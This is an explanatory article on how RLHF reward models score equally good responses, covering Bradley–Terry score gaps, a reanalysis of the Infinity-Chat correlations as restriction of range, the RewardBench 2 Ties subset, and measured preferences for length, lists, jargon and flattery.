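# How reward models score equally good but different responses

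## What does a reward model score, and when are two responses equally good?

A reward model is a program that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, the response's score. Companies that build chat assistants use reward models after pretraining, the stage at which a language model learns to predict text. Predicting text well does not by itself make an assistant helpful, and nobody can write down a formula for a helpful answer. Developers therefore collect judgements about answers, fit a reward model to those judgements, and then adjust the language model to write answers that score higher. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

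Many requests to an assistant, such as for a metaphor, a birthday message or an explanation of inflation, are open-ended, meaning that many different responses would be acceptable. A reward model still gives each response a numerical score, and two responses rarely get the same score. What the difference means depends on how the model arrived at the scores.

### From comparisons to scores

Building a reward model starts with a set of prompts. One or more language models write several responses to each prompt, and an annotator picks the better of two. The prompt, the two responses and the annotator's label make up a preference pair. The annotator can be a person or a language model. In *RewardBench 2*, a benchmark for reward models, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained their own reward models on two collections: 270,000 comparisons judged by the language model GPT-4o, and 80,000 from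 existing preference datasets.

The usual reason for asking raters to compare responses rather than mark them out of ten, given in *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), is that a rater may have no idea whether an answer deserves 7.3 or 8.1 but still be confident about which of two answers is more accurate or safer. Some evidence for this comes from *Tailoring Vaccine Messaging with Common-Ground Opinions* (2024), where annotators agreed on 57.3% of direct comparisons but only 44.2% of absolute scores for single responses. Part of the difference may be due to chance, since two people are more likely to agree by luck when they have fewer options.

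A reward model is usually a language model with a different last layer. An ordinary language model's last layer turns its internal state into a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper that introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, describes replacing that layer with one that outputs a single number. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this design as the current default. The network reads the prompt and the response, and a small linear layer converts its internal state at the last token into the score. This takes one pass and involves no written reasoning.

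What ties the scores to the labels is a rule that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952, a close relative of the rating system in chess. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the chance that an annotator prefers response A to response B is

P(A over B) = σ(r_A − r_B), with σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

Here r_A and r_B are the two scores, and σ, the logistic function, squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. The difference r_A − r_B is the score gap. Turned round, the formula gives the gap that corresponds to a given share of people:

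r_A − r_B = ln( P / (1 − P) ).

If 60 people in 100 prefer A, the odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5, and the gap is ln 1.5, about 0.41.

| Share preferring A | Odds | Score gap |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0 |
| 55% | 1.22 | 0.20 |
| 60% | 1.5 | 0.41 |
| 75% | 3 | 1.10 |
| 90% | 9 | 2.20 |
| 99% | 99 | 4.60 |

Training produces these values by minimising −ln σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), averaged over the preference pairs. Each label for A pushes the gap r_A − r_B up, and each label for B pushes it down, with a strength equal to the probability the model currently gives to the opposite choice. Suppose 60 annotators chose A, 40 chose B, and the model currently gives A a probability of p. The upward pushes total 60(1 − p) and the downward ones 40p, so they balance at p = 0.6, the share of annotators who chose A.

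That balance needs many labels on one pair, and most pairs get only one or a handful. A single label has no balance point, because the loss keeps falling as the gap grows. The gap stays limited because the same network has to fit every other pair, and because developers most commonly train for a single pass through the data to avoid overfitting. A pair's gap is therefore largely an extrapolation from labels on similar pairs.

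Standard Bradley–Terry labels also can't record a tie, so the annotator has to pick one response even when neither is better. The formula itself allows equal scores, which give each response a 50% chance of being preferred. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a study guide, lists the lack of ties as a limitation but slightly overstates it by concluding that the model forces a strict preference.

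### Only gaps within one prompt carry meaning

Suppose a reward model gives two limericks 3.0 and 2.6, and gives two answers to a question about tax −1.0 and −1.4. It is tempting to conclude that the limericks are better than the tax answers, or that the model "likes" poetry. Neither follows. Add 4 to both tax scores and every comparison that the model ever learned from comes out as before. Zhao's proof of the general case takes one line: for any quantity c(x) that depends only on the prompt x,

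[r(x, A) + c(x)] − [r(x, B) + c(x)] = r(x, A) − r(x, B).

*Poolwise* (2026), which concerns selection across prompts, shows that adding a different constant to each prompt's scores does not change the training loss, the accuracy on pairs or the ranking within each prompt. However, it can change the share of the variation in scores that lies between prompts to any value from zero to just short of one. When a model learns from absolute ratings by regression, the ratings determine the level of its scores, because the loss penalises the distance between score and rating.

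Doubling every score also doubles the gap between two responses, so a gap of 0.41, which predicts a 60:40 preference, becomes one that predicts 69:31. This changes the Bradley–Terry loss, but not the result of a test that only counts how often the better response scores higher. A reward model can therefore rank responses well but wrongly predict how many people would agree with the ranking. Calibration is the agreement between predicted preference probabilities and the observed shares of people who prefer each response. Without it, a gap of 0.41 from one reward model need not mean the same as a gap of 0.41 from another.

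Giving each response a single score also means the gaps between scores must add up. If A beats B by 60:40 and B beats C by 60:40, then A has to beat C by 69:31. People's choices don't always fit this pattern. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026), a theoretical study of annotators who attend to only some of what they read, shows that scores can reproduce the choices if and only if the log odds sum to zero around every closed loop of comparisons. When annotators pay more attention in some comparisons than in others, the sums are generally not zero, so no set of scores fits exactly. Practitioners fit the model anyway and get scores that only approximate the choices.

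### How developers use the scores

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-n, in which a language model writes n responses to a prompt and the system returns the one with the highest score. This leaves the language model unchanged. Reinforcement learning uses the scores to train the language model, which is then called the policy, meaning the probability distribution over responses that it defines for each prompt. An algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation makes the policy's high-scoring responses more likely, while a penalty keeps the policy close to a reference model, usually the same language model before reward training. The objective is the average score minus β times the policy's divergence from the reference model. β, the regularisation strength, helps determine how far a given score gap shifts what the policy writes. Developers also use the reward model in place of annotators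 to rank new responses, then train on the top-ranked ones or build new preference pairs from the ranking. Best-of-n and this kind of relabelling use only the order of the scores, so a lead of 0.01 has the same effect as a lead of 4, whereas reinforcement learning also takes the size of the gap into account.

### Three senses of "equally good"

Whether a score difference of 0.01 or 4 between two responses is a fault depends on what "equally good" means, and people use the phrase in at least three ways. It can mean indifference, where no one who compares the responses prefers either one. It can mean an even split, where people have preferences, possibly strong ones, but equal numbers favor each response. Or it can mean that both responses meet a standard, regardless of which one people prefer.

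Malik and colleagues use the request "name a colour of the rainbow" to explain Ties, a part of their benchmark made up of 102 prompts with several correct answers each. For this request, seven answers are correct and infinitely many are wrong. The person asking is plausibly indifferent between the correct answers, since "green" is as useful to them as "red". But annotators who have to choose between the two might go by a favourite colour or the habit of reciting the rainbow from red onwards, and the labels could then favour one answer even though hardly anybody cares which they get.

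It is harder to believe that a reader would be indifferent between two metaphors about time. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave the request "Write a metaphor about time" to 25 language models, 50 times each. The responses formed two visible clusters, a large one around time as a river and a smaller one around time as a weaver. Both metaphors answer the request, but some readers will prefer the weaver because they have seen the river too often, and others will find the weaver laboured. If these two groups are the same size, the metaphors are equally good in the sense that readers' preferences split evenly. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human judgements per item on such material and observed that annotators often prefer different answers that have similar average ratings.

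Few people are indifferent between a terse and a detailed explanation. A nurse checking one fact about a vaccine wants two sentences, while a student new to the subject wants the steps. *Diverging Preferences* (2024), an analysis of why annotators disagree, attributes disputes over style, including whether to answer in paragraphs or a list, more to individual taste than to content. It also finds disputes that arise because a response suits readers with one background or goal and not another. Whether annotators split evenly between two responses therefore depends on who the annotators are. If half the nurses in an evenly split group were replaced with students, the two explanations would no longer be tied, even though their wording was the same.

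A reward model that accurately predicts people's preferences should give a score gap of zero both when readers are indifferent and when they are evenly split, because a forced choice comes out at 50:50 in both cases. In an even split, the zero can conceal strong preferences. Suppose half the readers would pick the terse explanation nine times in ten and the other half would pick the detailed one nine times in ten. A reward model fitted to either group alone would give a gap of 2.20, in opposite directions for the two groups, while one fitted to both groups together would give a gap of 0.

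Meeting a standard does not determine how far apart two responses' scores should be. If 60% of readers prefer the weaver metaphor to the river metaphor, a faithful gap is 0.41, even though both metaphors pass. A developer who cares only about the standard wants a score that is flat above the threshold, and comparisons between acceptable responses will not produce one unless people are evenly divided. The scoring rule that Malik and colleagues chose for Ties lies in between. It rewards a model for scoring every correct answer above every incorrect one, and for keeping the spread between the highest and lowest correct answers smaller than the margin between correct and incorrect ones. "Red" may outscore "violet", provided that the gap to a wrong answer such as "brown" is larger. They chose this rule because reinforcement learning should then push more strongly towards correctness than towards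 a narrower range of correct answers.

### What a gap of zero leaves out

A score gap of zero between two responses could mean that people are indifferent or that they are evenly split. The two cases look the same because standard reward learning keeps the score and discards the variation in people's evaluations, as *Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out. The paper suggests that a learned variance term might recover some of that variation. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives Bradley–Terry as a special case of a broader probabilistic reward model, under particular assumptions about the distributions.

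Asking the same person twice would also distinguish indifference from firm taste. Somebody who is indifferent should choose the same response about half the time, and somebody with a firm taste nearly always. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of assistants that draw on stored facts about their users, had 10 participants repeat their comparisons after three days. They chose the same response again in 73.9% of cases where they had first called it much better, and in 58.6% where they had called it slightly better. The whole test had only 75 comparisons, so the second figure is hard to distinguish from chance, which is roughly what one would expect near indifference. The result also fits a common theoretical assumption. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) models the chance that an annotator orders two responses consistently as one half when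 the underlying scores are equal, rising with the size of the gap.

Most preference datasets contain no repeat labels from the same annotator, so hesitation cannot be distinguished from disagreement between annotators. The two also seem to occur together. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) recorded how annotators read the responses before choosing, and found that those who went back and forth between the two responses at least twice disagreed with one another more often. The paper interprets this rereading as a sign of indecision, so some apparent differences in taste may come from annotators who could not decide.

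Judgments still depend on the judge when responses are held to a standard instead of compared with each other. In *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark on when an assistant should apply a user's remembered preferences, two annotators marked every acceptable reply instead of choosing the best one. Across 400 situations, both annotators found no acceptable reply in 20, and only one of them found none in another 26. The coding scheme in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) allows for such disagreement. A response is clearly good if the coder can find no reasonable criticism of it, clearly bad if any attentive reader would notice its failure, and subjective if the coder can make a compelling case for both a high and a low rating. Two clearly good responses are equal by this standard, but when a response is subjective, people disagree about the standard itself.

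People seem to agree more about what is bad than about what is good. In *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model* (Son, Ko and colleagues, 2024), pairs of annotators rated responses to 90 Korean-language instructions from 1 to 5, using a scoring rubric and a model answer. The two annotators gave identical scores 52.2% of the time. Agreement was highest on responses that scored 1 and fell steadily towards those that scored 5. The limits of the scale can't fully explain this difference, since 1 and 5 are both endpoints, but agreement on a score also depends on how common that score is. However, in an older study, *Answer Interaction in Non-factoid Question Answering Systems* (2019), crowd workers highlighted the words that made an answer good or bad, and they overlapped more on what made a good answer good. The two findings can both be true because the tasks differ. Two people can point to the same helpful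 sentence and still disagree about whether the answer deserves a 4 or a 5. If the Korean pattern is general, labels on pairs of good responses carry less information than labels that compare a good response with a bad one, and a faithful reward model should usually score good responses close together.

### Systematic preference

A single nonzero gap between two acceptable responses reveals little. The score may have moved because of an odd word, and another pair might show the reverse. The question becomes answerable when many pairs differ in the same way. Let f be a feature such as a bulleted layout, and collect pairs in which both responses answer the same prompt, match in quality, and differ only in that one response has f and the other lacks it. The reward model's systematic preference for f is the average gap over those pairs:

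D_f = average of [ r(x, response with f) − r(x, response without f) ].

Both responses in each pair share a prompt, so the arbitrary per-prompt constant cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. The gap still depends on each model's scale, so anyone comparing two reward models has to first convert the gaps to probabilities or divide them by the spread of each model's scores.

Random scoring error raises the gap in some pairs and lowers it in others, so it shrinks in the average as pairs accumulate, while a systematic preference remains. If gaps have a standard deviation of 1, the average has a standard error of about 0.1 over 100 pairs and about 0.02 over 2,500. An average gap of 0.2 would be doubtful with 100 pairs but quite secure with 2,500.

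A statistically reliable average gap between scores is not necessarily an error. If 55% of people prefer an explanation with a concrete example, other things being equal, a faithful reward model scores the version with the example 0.20 higher every time. That is a systematic preference by the definition above, but it correctly reflects a slight majority. If the average gap were 1.10, the model would be predicting a 75:25 split where people divide 55:45, and the excess would be the model's error. Whether a gap could reflect a real preference depends on how the pairs were matched. If people are indifferent between the two responses in each pair, or split evenly, the faithful gap is zero and any reliable average gap is an error. If the responses merely meet the same standard, people may still prefer one of them, so an average gap is hard to interpret until someone has asked them which they prefer.

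Even then, the majority preference in the labels may differ from the one people would form on reflection. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* considers annotators who, when they do not read closely, fall back on a default such as a liking for familiar formats or concise answers. A default of this kind satisfies the loop condition, so Bradley–Terry scores can represent it perfectly and the problem cannot be detected from the fit. Suppose careful readers would favour the detailed explanation by 0.3, and the default adds 0.5 in favour of the concise one. The labels then favour the concise explanation by 0.2, about 55:45, and a reward model that reproduces them reverses the preference careful readers would have.

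## How do reward models score responses that people rate alike?

Testing how a reward model scores equally good responses requires responses that people rate alike, and finding them takes many judgements per item. Suppose people are evenly split over which of two responses is better. If three annotators must each pick one, they will all pick the same one a quarter of the time by chance, and it will look like the clear winner. With 25 annotators, a split of 18 to 7 or more lopsided happens only about 4% of the time. Preference datasets typically have around three labels per item, which is too few to identify ties with any confidence. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 per item in a rating study they ran alongside their better-known work on how similar the outputs of different language models are.

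### The Infinity-Chat ratings

The prompts came from Infinity-Chat, a collection of about 26,000 open-ended requests based on what real users had typed into a chatbot. Jiang and colleagues took 50 prompts from a hand-checked subset and recruited 2,296 annotators through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. All of the annotators spoke English as their first language, and nearly three quarters were American or British.

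In one task, annotators rated single responses from 1 to 5 for overall quality. With 15 responses per prompt and 25 annotators per response, this produced 18,750 ratings. In the other task, they compared two responses to the same prompt and marked the first or the second as slightly or much better, or marked the two as similar or hard to tell apart. Ten pairs per prompt gave 500 pairs and 12,500 labels.

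One pair was two short Google ads for a mobile car-cleaning business. The request limited each sentence to 30 characters, but the first ad has a sentence of 44 characters and the second has one of 33. Annotators might prefer the second ad for coming closer to the limit, or the first for its sales pitch. The instructions told them to follow their intuition when unsure. A close vote on such a pair doesn't necessarily mean that both responses did the job well. On some pairs, the votes were spread almost evenly over all five options, which looks more like disagreement than a shared lack of preference.

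Jiang and colleagues then scored the same responses with six reward models from 2024 that ranked near the top of RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2. For comparison, they used four automated judges (language models prompted to rate a response from 1 to 5) and the perplexities of 56 ordinary language models. Perplexity is lower when a language model assigns a text higher probability, and the study counted low perplexity as a high score.

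For each pair, the researchers correlated the difference between the two scores with the difference in people's ratings. A correlation of 1 would mean that the differences match perfectly, and 0 that they are unrelated. (The coefficients are labeled Pearson correlations in the main text and Spearman correlations, which use ranks, in the table captions, but the argument below holds either way.) To isolate responses of similar quality, they ranked the 500 pairs by how many annotators had chosen "similar" and recalculated the correlations on the top 300. The correlation fell for every reward model. For the best of them, Tulu-3-8B-RM from the Allen Institute for AI, it fell by about half, from 0.404 to 0.205.

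Jiang and colleagues conclude that reward models' scores correlate less well with average human ratings when responses are of comparable quality. They call this correlation "calibration", though it doesn't measure whether predicted probabilities are accurate. They also write that reward models tend to give such responses substantially different scores, so training treats one as clearly better when people regard both as valid. This would be a serious fault, but the lower correlation is weak evidence for it.

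### Why the correlation would fall anyway

A kitchen scale that is off by a few grams will rank a melon, an apple and a grape correctly, but it will do badly at ranking a dozen eggs, because the same error matters more when the weights are closer together. Statisticians call this restriction of range.

The same thing happens with reward models. Suppose that a model's score gap on each pair equals the difference people see, plus random error with a standard deviation of 1. If the differences people see have a standard deviation of s, then

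correlation = s / √(s² + 1).

With s = 1, the correlation is 0.71. If a researcher keeps only pairs that people rate alike, so that s falls to 0.3, the correlation drops to 0.29, even though the model's errors are the same. Part of the measured error also comes from the human ratings, because an average over 25 annotators is itself uncertain.

If people saw no difference between the responses in any pair, a reward model's scores would have no human preference to correlate with. The correlation would be about zero for every reward model, whether it scored the two responses almost the same or far apart. So the better a researcher isolates equally good responses, the less the correlation shows about how a reward model scores them.

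It is possible to estimate how large a fall restriction of range would produce here. If the differences people see follow a bell curve, then keeping the 60% of pairs closest to zero reduces their standard deviation to 46% of its original value. For a model with a correlation of r on all pairs, the expected correlation on the remaining ones is

u·r / √(1 − r² + u²r²), with u = 0.46.

The last column of the table applies this formula to the published correlations.

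| Reward model | All 500 pairs | 300 most similar pairs | Expected from restricted range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-3-8B-RM | 0.404 | 0.205 | 0.20 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 0.246 | 0.154 | 0.12 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 0.172 | 0.032 | 0.08 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 0.164 | 0.123 | 0.08 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 0.158 | 0.027 | 0.07 |
| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | 0.054 | −0.003 | 0.03 |

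A correlation measured on 300 pairs has a standard error of about 0.06, and every observed value lies within 0.05 of the expected one, three above and three below. Correlations fell similarly for scores unrelated to reward modelling. When Jiang and colleagues used the perplexity of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, the correlation fell from 0.431 to 0.246.

The estimate may be off because the study selected pairs by the number of "similar" votes, not by how close the average was to zero. A pair can collect 12 "similar" votes while the other 13 annotators split 11 to 2, so the selected pairs may vary more than the bell-curve calculation assumes. If the standard deviation had fallen only to 70% of its original value, Tulu-3-8B-RM and the two Skywork models would have lost 0.08 to 0.09 more than expected, which might point to a real weakness on similar responses. The correlations alone can't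 settle whether that weakness exists, but they can be explained without it.

Jiang and colleagues also measured how well reward model scores correlate with people's ratings of single responses when those responses have similar average ratings. They selected the similar responses in several ways, some within each prompt and others from the whole pool of 750. Averaged over the six reward models, the correlation was 0.330 on the full pool, between 0.28 and 0.33 after selection within prompts, and between 0.10 and 0.25 after selection from the whole pool. Selection within prompts keeps much of the variation in ratings, because it keeps both the prompts whose answers people rated highly and those whose answers they rated poorly. Selection from the whole pool removes that variation. The correlation mostly fell where the variation did, as restriction of range predicts. The automated judges fit this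 pattern less well, since their average correlation also fell after selection within prompts, from 0.305 to as low as 0.206.

These single-response correlations are harder to interpret than the pairwise ones because they compare scores across prompts, and a reward model trained on comparisons can shift all its scores for a prompt by an arbitrary amount. For example, QRM-Gemma-2-27B's correlation was 0.332 on single responses but only 0.054 on pairs, so its scores may have reflected which prompts tend to get good answers more than which answer to a given prompt is better.

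### What the ratings do reveal

The correlations for all 500 pairs are more informative because they don't depend on how anyone selected a subset. Five of the six reward models had correlations below 0.25, so their scores contained little information about which of two responses to an open-ended request people would prefer on average. Perplexity did better than those five reward models for all 56 language models, with correlations from 0.314 to 0.463. This suggests that these reward models were missing something fairly easy to detect. It doesn't show that perplexity is a good measure of a metaphor's quality, since predictable text may simply share some property that annotators like, such as fluency.

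Restriction of range probably matters here too. The pairs are language models' answers to fairly easy requests, so most of the answers are presumably decent. Reward models also have to separate good answers from wrong, harmful or irrelevant ones, and a model that is bad at ranking decent ad copy can still be good at spotting a wrong answer.

None of these numbers measures the size of the score gaps. Suppose one reward model gives three pairs gaps of 0.02, −0.01 and 0.03, and another gives them gaps of 2, −1 and 3. Both models have exactly the same correlation with human ratings, but the first scores the responses in each pair almost equally, while the second gives one response a much higher score. The two sets of scores would affect reinforcement learning very differently unless the developer rescaled them. Jiang and colleagues also standardised the reward models' outputs, so the scores they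 compared were no longer in the original units.

The same data could support a more direct test. A researcher could average the absolute score gaps on the pairs that the 25 annotators split evenly on. An average of 0.85 would correspond to a predicted split of 70:30 where people split 50:50. Random error makes this average positive for any real model, so the researcher would also need the average gap on pairs where people clearly agree, for comparison. An average gap of 0.1 on the evenly split pairs and 2 on the pairs with clear agreement would be close to ideal, whereas 2 on both would support the claim that reward models pick arbitrary winners.

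### Pairs that divide annotators

Jiang and colleagues also looked at pairs on which annotators disagreed. They expected reward models to do worse there, because developers mostly train them on examples where people agree. They gave each pair a disagreement score:

disagreement = 1 − ( max(C₁, C₂) + 0.5·C_tie ) / 25.

Here C₁ is the number of annotators who preferred the first response, C₂ is the number who preferred the second, and C_tie is the number who called them similar. If all 25 annotators prefer the first response, the score is 0. If 13 prefer the first and 12 prefer the second, the score is 0.48. If all 25 call the responses similar, the score is 0.5, the highest possible value.

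This happens because the formula simplifies. The larger of two numbers equals half their sum plus half their difference, and the three counts add up to 25, so

disagreement = ½ − |C₁ − C₂| / 50.

The measure depends only on how close the vote was, so it doesn't distinguish pairs that people were all indifferent to from pairs they disagreed about. The "disputed" pairs in this part of the study include both kinds.

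On the 65% of pairs with the closest votes, all five models' correlations were between 0.02 and 0.08 lower than the calculation used above predicts. The correlations were 0.169 for Tulu-3-8B-RM (0.22 expected), 0.108 for INF-ORM (0.13), 0.035 for Nemotron (0.08), 0.020 for the first Skywork model (0.09) and −0.001 for the second (0.08). The calculation fits this case better because the study selected these pairs by the closeness of the vote itself. The shortfall might mean reward models are worse on contested pairs than restriction of range alone would make them. However, all five scored the same 325 pairs, so an unlucky set of pairs would have lowered all five correlations.

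When GPT-4o judged overall quality, its correlation depended heavily on how the pairs were selected. It was 0.239 on all pairs and 0.204 on the 65% with the most "similar" votes, but only 0.032 on the 65% with the closest votes. A likely reason is that many of the pairs with the most "similar" votes still had a clear majority among the remaining annotators, and GPT-4o tended to agree with that majority.

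For single responses, the results depend even more on how disagreement is measured. Jiang and colleagues ranked responses by disagreement in six ways. Across these rankings, the reward models' average correlation on the 30 most disputed responses ranged from −0.07 to 0.38. With so few responses, each average has a standard error of nearly 0.2, so none is strong evidence.

Knowing why people disagree helps to interpret close votes. *Diverging Preferences* lists causes of disagreement found in 100 random disputed pairs from each of two preference datasets. Three of the researchers then labelled another 50 pairs from each dataset to check whether they would assign the same causes. The causes included format, taste, the reader's background and length. Earlier work had found that annotators as a group prefer longer responses, but individuals often disagreed about how much detail they wanted. A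 reward model can therefore learn a preference for length that is right on average but wrong for many readers.

Refusals were another common cause of disagreement. Annotators disagreed about whether a response should have declined a request as unsafe or beyond the model's abilities. They also disagreed when both responses were refusals, so people evidently care how an assistant refuses. Infinity-Chat excluded toxic requests, and its close pairs probably include few refusals, so its results may not apply to disagreements about refusals.

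### Questions with several right answers

For the Ties part of RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues used questions designed to have equivalent correct answers, such as the one about the colours of the rainbow, so they didn't have to find responses that people rate alike. They wrote the prompts by hand, with some help from AI models, and checked the correct and incorrect answers manually.

Under the scoring rule, every correct answer should score higher than every incorrect one, and the margin between the two groups should be larger than the spread among the correct answers. The table applies this rule to three invented reward models, where the margin is the gap between the lowest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring incorrect one.

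| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue, the highest correct answer | 2.5 | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| Indigo, the lowest correct answer | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Pink, the highest incorrect answer | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.9 |
| Are all correct answers above all incorrect ones? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Spread among correct answers | 0.9 | 2.4 | 0.9 |
| Margin over incorrect answers | 1.3 | 1.3 | −0.3 |
| Is the margin larger than the spread? | Yes | No | No |

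Model A passes both parts. Model B scores every rainbow colour above the other colours, but it scores blue so highly that it fails the second part. Model C scores pink above indigo and fails both. The benchmark combines the two parts into a weighted score, although the paper doesn't give the weights.

A model can pass while still scoring some correct answers higher than others. Model A's gap of 0.9 between blue and indigo corresponds to a predicted preference of 71:29. Model B would also pass if it gave pink −3 and kept its scores for the correct colours the same. Its margin would grow to 4.6, so its gap of 2.4 between blue and indigo, or roughly 92:8, would be acceptable. Multiplying every score by ten wouldn't change any of the results. This is sensible in a benchmark, because reward models use different scales, but it means that Ties, like the correlations, doesn't measure how large the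 gaps between equally good answers are on the Bradley–Terry scale.

In results from June 2025, a 70-billion-parameter reward model that Malik and colleagues trained from Llama 3.1 Instruct had the highest Ties score, 88.3 out of 100. Four of the reward models from the Infinity-Chat study also did well: INF-ORM scored 86.2, QRM-Gemma 83.2, and the two Skywork models 82.6 and 81.8. Language models acting as judges varied more. GPT-4.1 scored 85.4, Claude Opus 4 83.7 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 83.4, but Gemini 2.5 Pro scored only 69.7 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 67.2. Newer models have since replaced all of these judges.

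Judges have one advantage over ordinary reward models on this kind of question because they can express a tie. When Malik and colleagues asked judges to rate each answer from 1 to 10, the judges often gave several answers the same rating. This is right when the answers are equally good, as when seven correct answers all get a 9. The paper treats these ties as a lack of granularity, which they are when one of the answers is better.

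QRM-Gemma scored 83.2 on Ties, yet its preferences on the Infinity-Chat pairs were almost unrelated to people's. Ties mainly tests whether a reward model can identify correct answers and score wrong ones far below them. With two slogans or two metaphors about time, there may be no wrong answer, and factual knowledge helps little. A good Ties score is therefore weak evidence that a reward model scores acceptable pieces of writing evenly.

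### What changes a reward model's Ties score

Malik and colleagues trained about 120 reward models under controlled conditions, and their Ties scores depended heavily on the starting language model and the preference data. Reward models built on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct scored 62.4 when trained on the comparisons judged by GPT-4o, 56.0 on the collection from existing datasets, and 87.6 on the two combined. With the combined data, a reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 76.4, while one built on the same language model before instruction training scored 54.1. Using the 70-billion-parameter version of another starting model, Tulu 3 SFT, instead of the 8-billion-parameter version raised the score from 60.6 to 83.1.

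Part of this improvement may come from greater factual knowledge rather than from more equal scoring of tied answers. A reward model that hasn't learned that indigo is a colour of the rainbow will fail the first part of the rule, however evenly it scores the colours it has learned. Larger and better-trained language models have learned more facts, so they should pass that part more often. Because the benchmark reports only the combined score, readers can't tell whether a higher-scoring model has gained knowledge or lost an arbitrary preference.

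The effect of longer training is similarly ambiguous. With a moderate learning rate (the size of each adjustment during training), making three passes through the data instead of one raised one reward model's Ties score from 51.7 to 58.2. With a learning rate nearly seven times as high, the extra passes lowered the score from 40.3 to 31.1. The aggressive training may have inflated gaps between answers that deserve equal scores. But the model's average over the whole benchmark also fell, from 55.6 to 49.8, so it may just have become worse in general.

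It is also unclear whether a better Ties score leads to better or more varied output. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each choose the best of 16 responses on seven standard tests. The average RewardBench 2 score had a 0.87 correlation with performance on those tests, but the correlation for Ties was lower. They explain that Ties involves skills that the tests don't capture. Most of the tests consist of maths problems, programming tasks and questions with a single correct answer, so treating several good answers equally wouldn't improve a reward model's performance on them.

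## Which features of acceptable responses do reward models favour?

Reward models often score long responses higher than short ones. They may favour length itself, or long responses may contain more of what people asked for, and a correlation between length and score can't distinguish the two. The correlation can even be positive for a model that penalises added length. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, including Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time. The Skywork model's scores rose with length on that benchmark's responses (a rank correlation of 0.27). But padding the correct answers to maths problems made the model less likely to score them above wrong ones.

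Pooling responses to different prompts causes another problem, because scores aren't comparable across prompts. If prompts that call for long answers get higher scores, length will correlate with score even if it has no effect on scores within any prompt. When Fein and colleagues compared 64 responses to each prompt, the absolute correlation between length and score averaged only 0.10 across the five models.

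### Changing one feature at a time

A better test uses counterfactual pairs, which are two versions of a response that differ in only one feature. Researchers usually create them by asking a language model to rewrite existing responses, for example by turning a list into prose without changing anything else. The average score gap over many pairs is the reward model's systematic preference for the feature.

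However, the rewriter usually changes other features too. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) showed this in *RATE*, using film reviews. They chose a feature that should not affect the score, whether a review starts with a vowel, and added typos only to the reviews that did. They then asked GPT-4o to change how each review started, but it also corrected the typos. One misspelled review that began with "It" scored −7.6, and its rewrite, which began with "Great", scored −5.6. Comparing the two would make starting with a vowel appear to lower the score by two points.

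Reber and colleagues' solution is to rewrite the rewrite. Let y be a response that has the feature, y′ the rewrite without it, and y″ a second rewrite that puts it back. The two estimates are

one rewrite: r(x, y) − r(x, y′)

two rewrites: r(x, y″) − r(x, y′).

When GPT-4o rewrote the review to start with "It" again, the typos stayed corrected and the score stayed at −5.6. The two-rewrite estimate is therefore zero, as it should be. As the researchers added more typos, the one-rewrite estimate and a plain comparison of averages both moved further from zero, while the two-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero.

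Reber and colleagues prove that the correction works on average under two conditions. The rewriter's unwanted changes must not depend on whether it is adding or removing the feature, and their effect on the score must simply add to the feature's own effect. The first condition may not hold for length, since a rewriter may add a fact when it lengthens a response and drop one when it shortens it.

Another method, regression, can compare many features at once. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4 Turbo to label the responses in 160,800 preference pairs from Anthropic for 19 features. It then estimated how much each feature added to a small reward model's scores, with a separate constant for each prompt. Harmless responses scored 2.09 higher than harmful ones with otherwise identical labels, and eloquent responses scored 0.81 higher than plain ones. On the Bradley–Terry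 scale, these gaps predict that the harmless response would be preferred 89% of the time and the eloquent one 69%. In an earlier version of the reward model, not yet trained on this dataset, the gaps were −0.85 for harmlessness and 1.40 for eloquence. Training on the dataset therefore taught the model to favour harmlessness, as intended, and weakened its preference for eloquence, though that preference remained substantial.

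The regression controls only for what the labels capture. Eloquent responses might also be more accurate, and people may like eloquence too, so the 0.81 may not all be error. The reward model scored the rejected response higher in 26% of pairs, but some of those human labels were probably doubtful. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human label only 34% of the time where the reward model had been wrong both before and after training on the dataset, compared with 86% where the reward model had been right both times.

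### Length

Using rewritten pairs of responses, Reber and colleagues found that length affected scores much less than a plain comparison of averages suggested. They conclude that the "length bias" of reward models may be mostly an artefact of poor measurement. One of the reward models they studied was designed to correct the length bias of another, and that improvement was also smaller than it first appeared.

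But a small preference for length can still be an error if people prefer brevity. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used the two-rewrite method to vary five features, with 100 questions for each. Three annotators judged each pair. The table compares the annotators' majority choices with the averaged choices of four reward models.

| Feature added to the response | Share of pairs where reward models preferred it | Share where most annotators preferred it |
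|---|---|---|
| List or similar structure | 89.5% | About the same |
| Extra length | 60.1% | 33.7% |
| Vagueness | About 61% | Much lower |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% |
| Flattery | Somewhat below annotators | About 50% |

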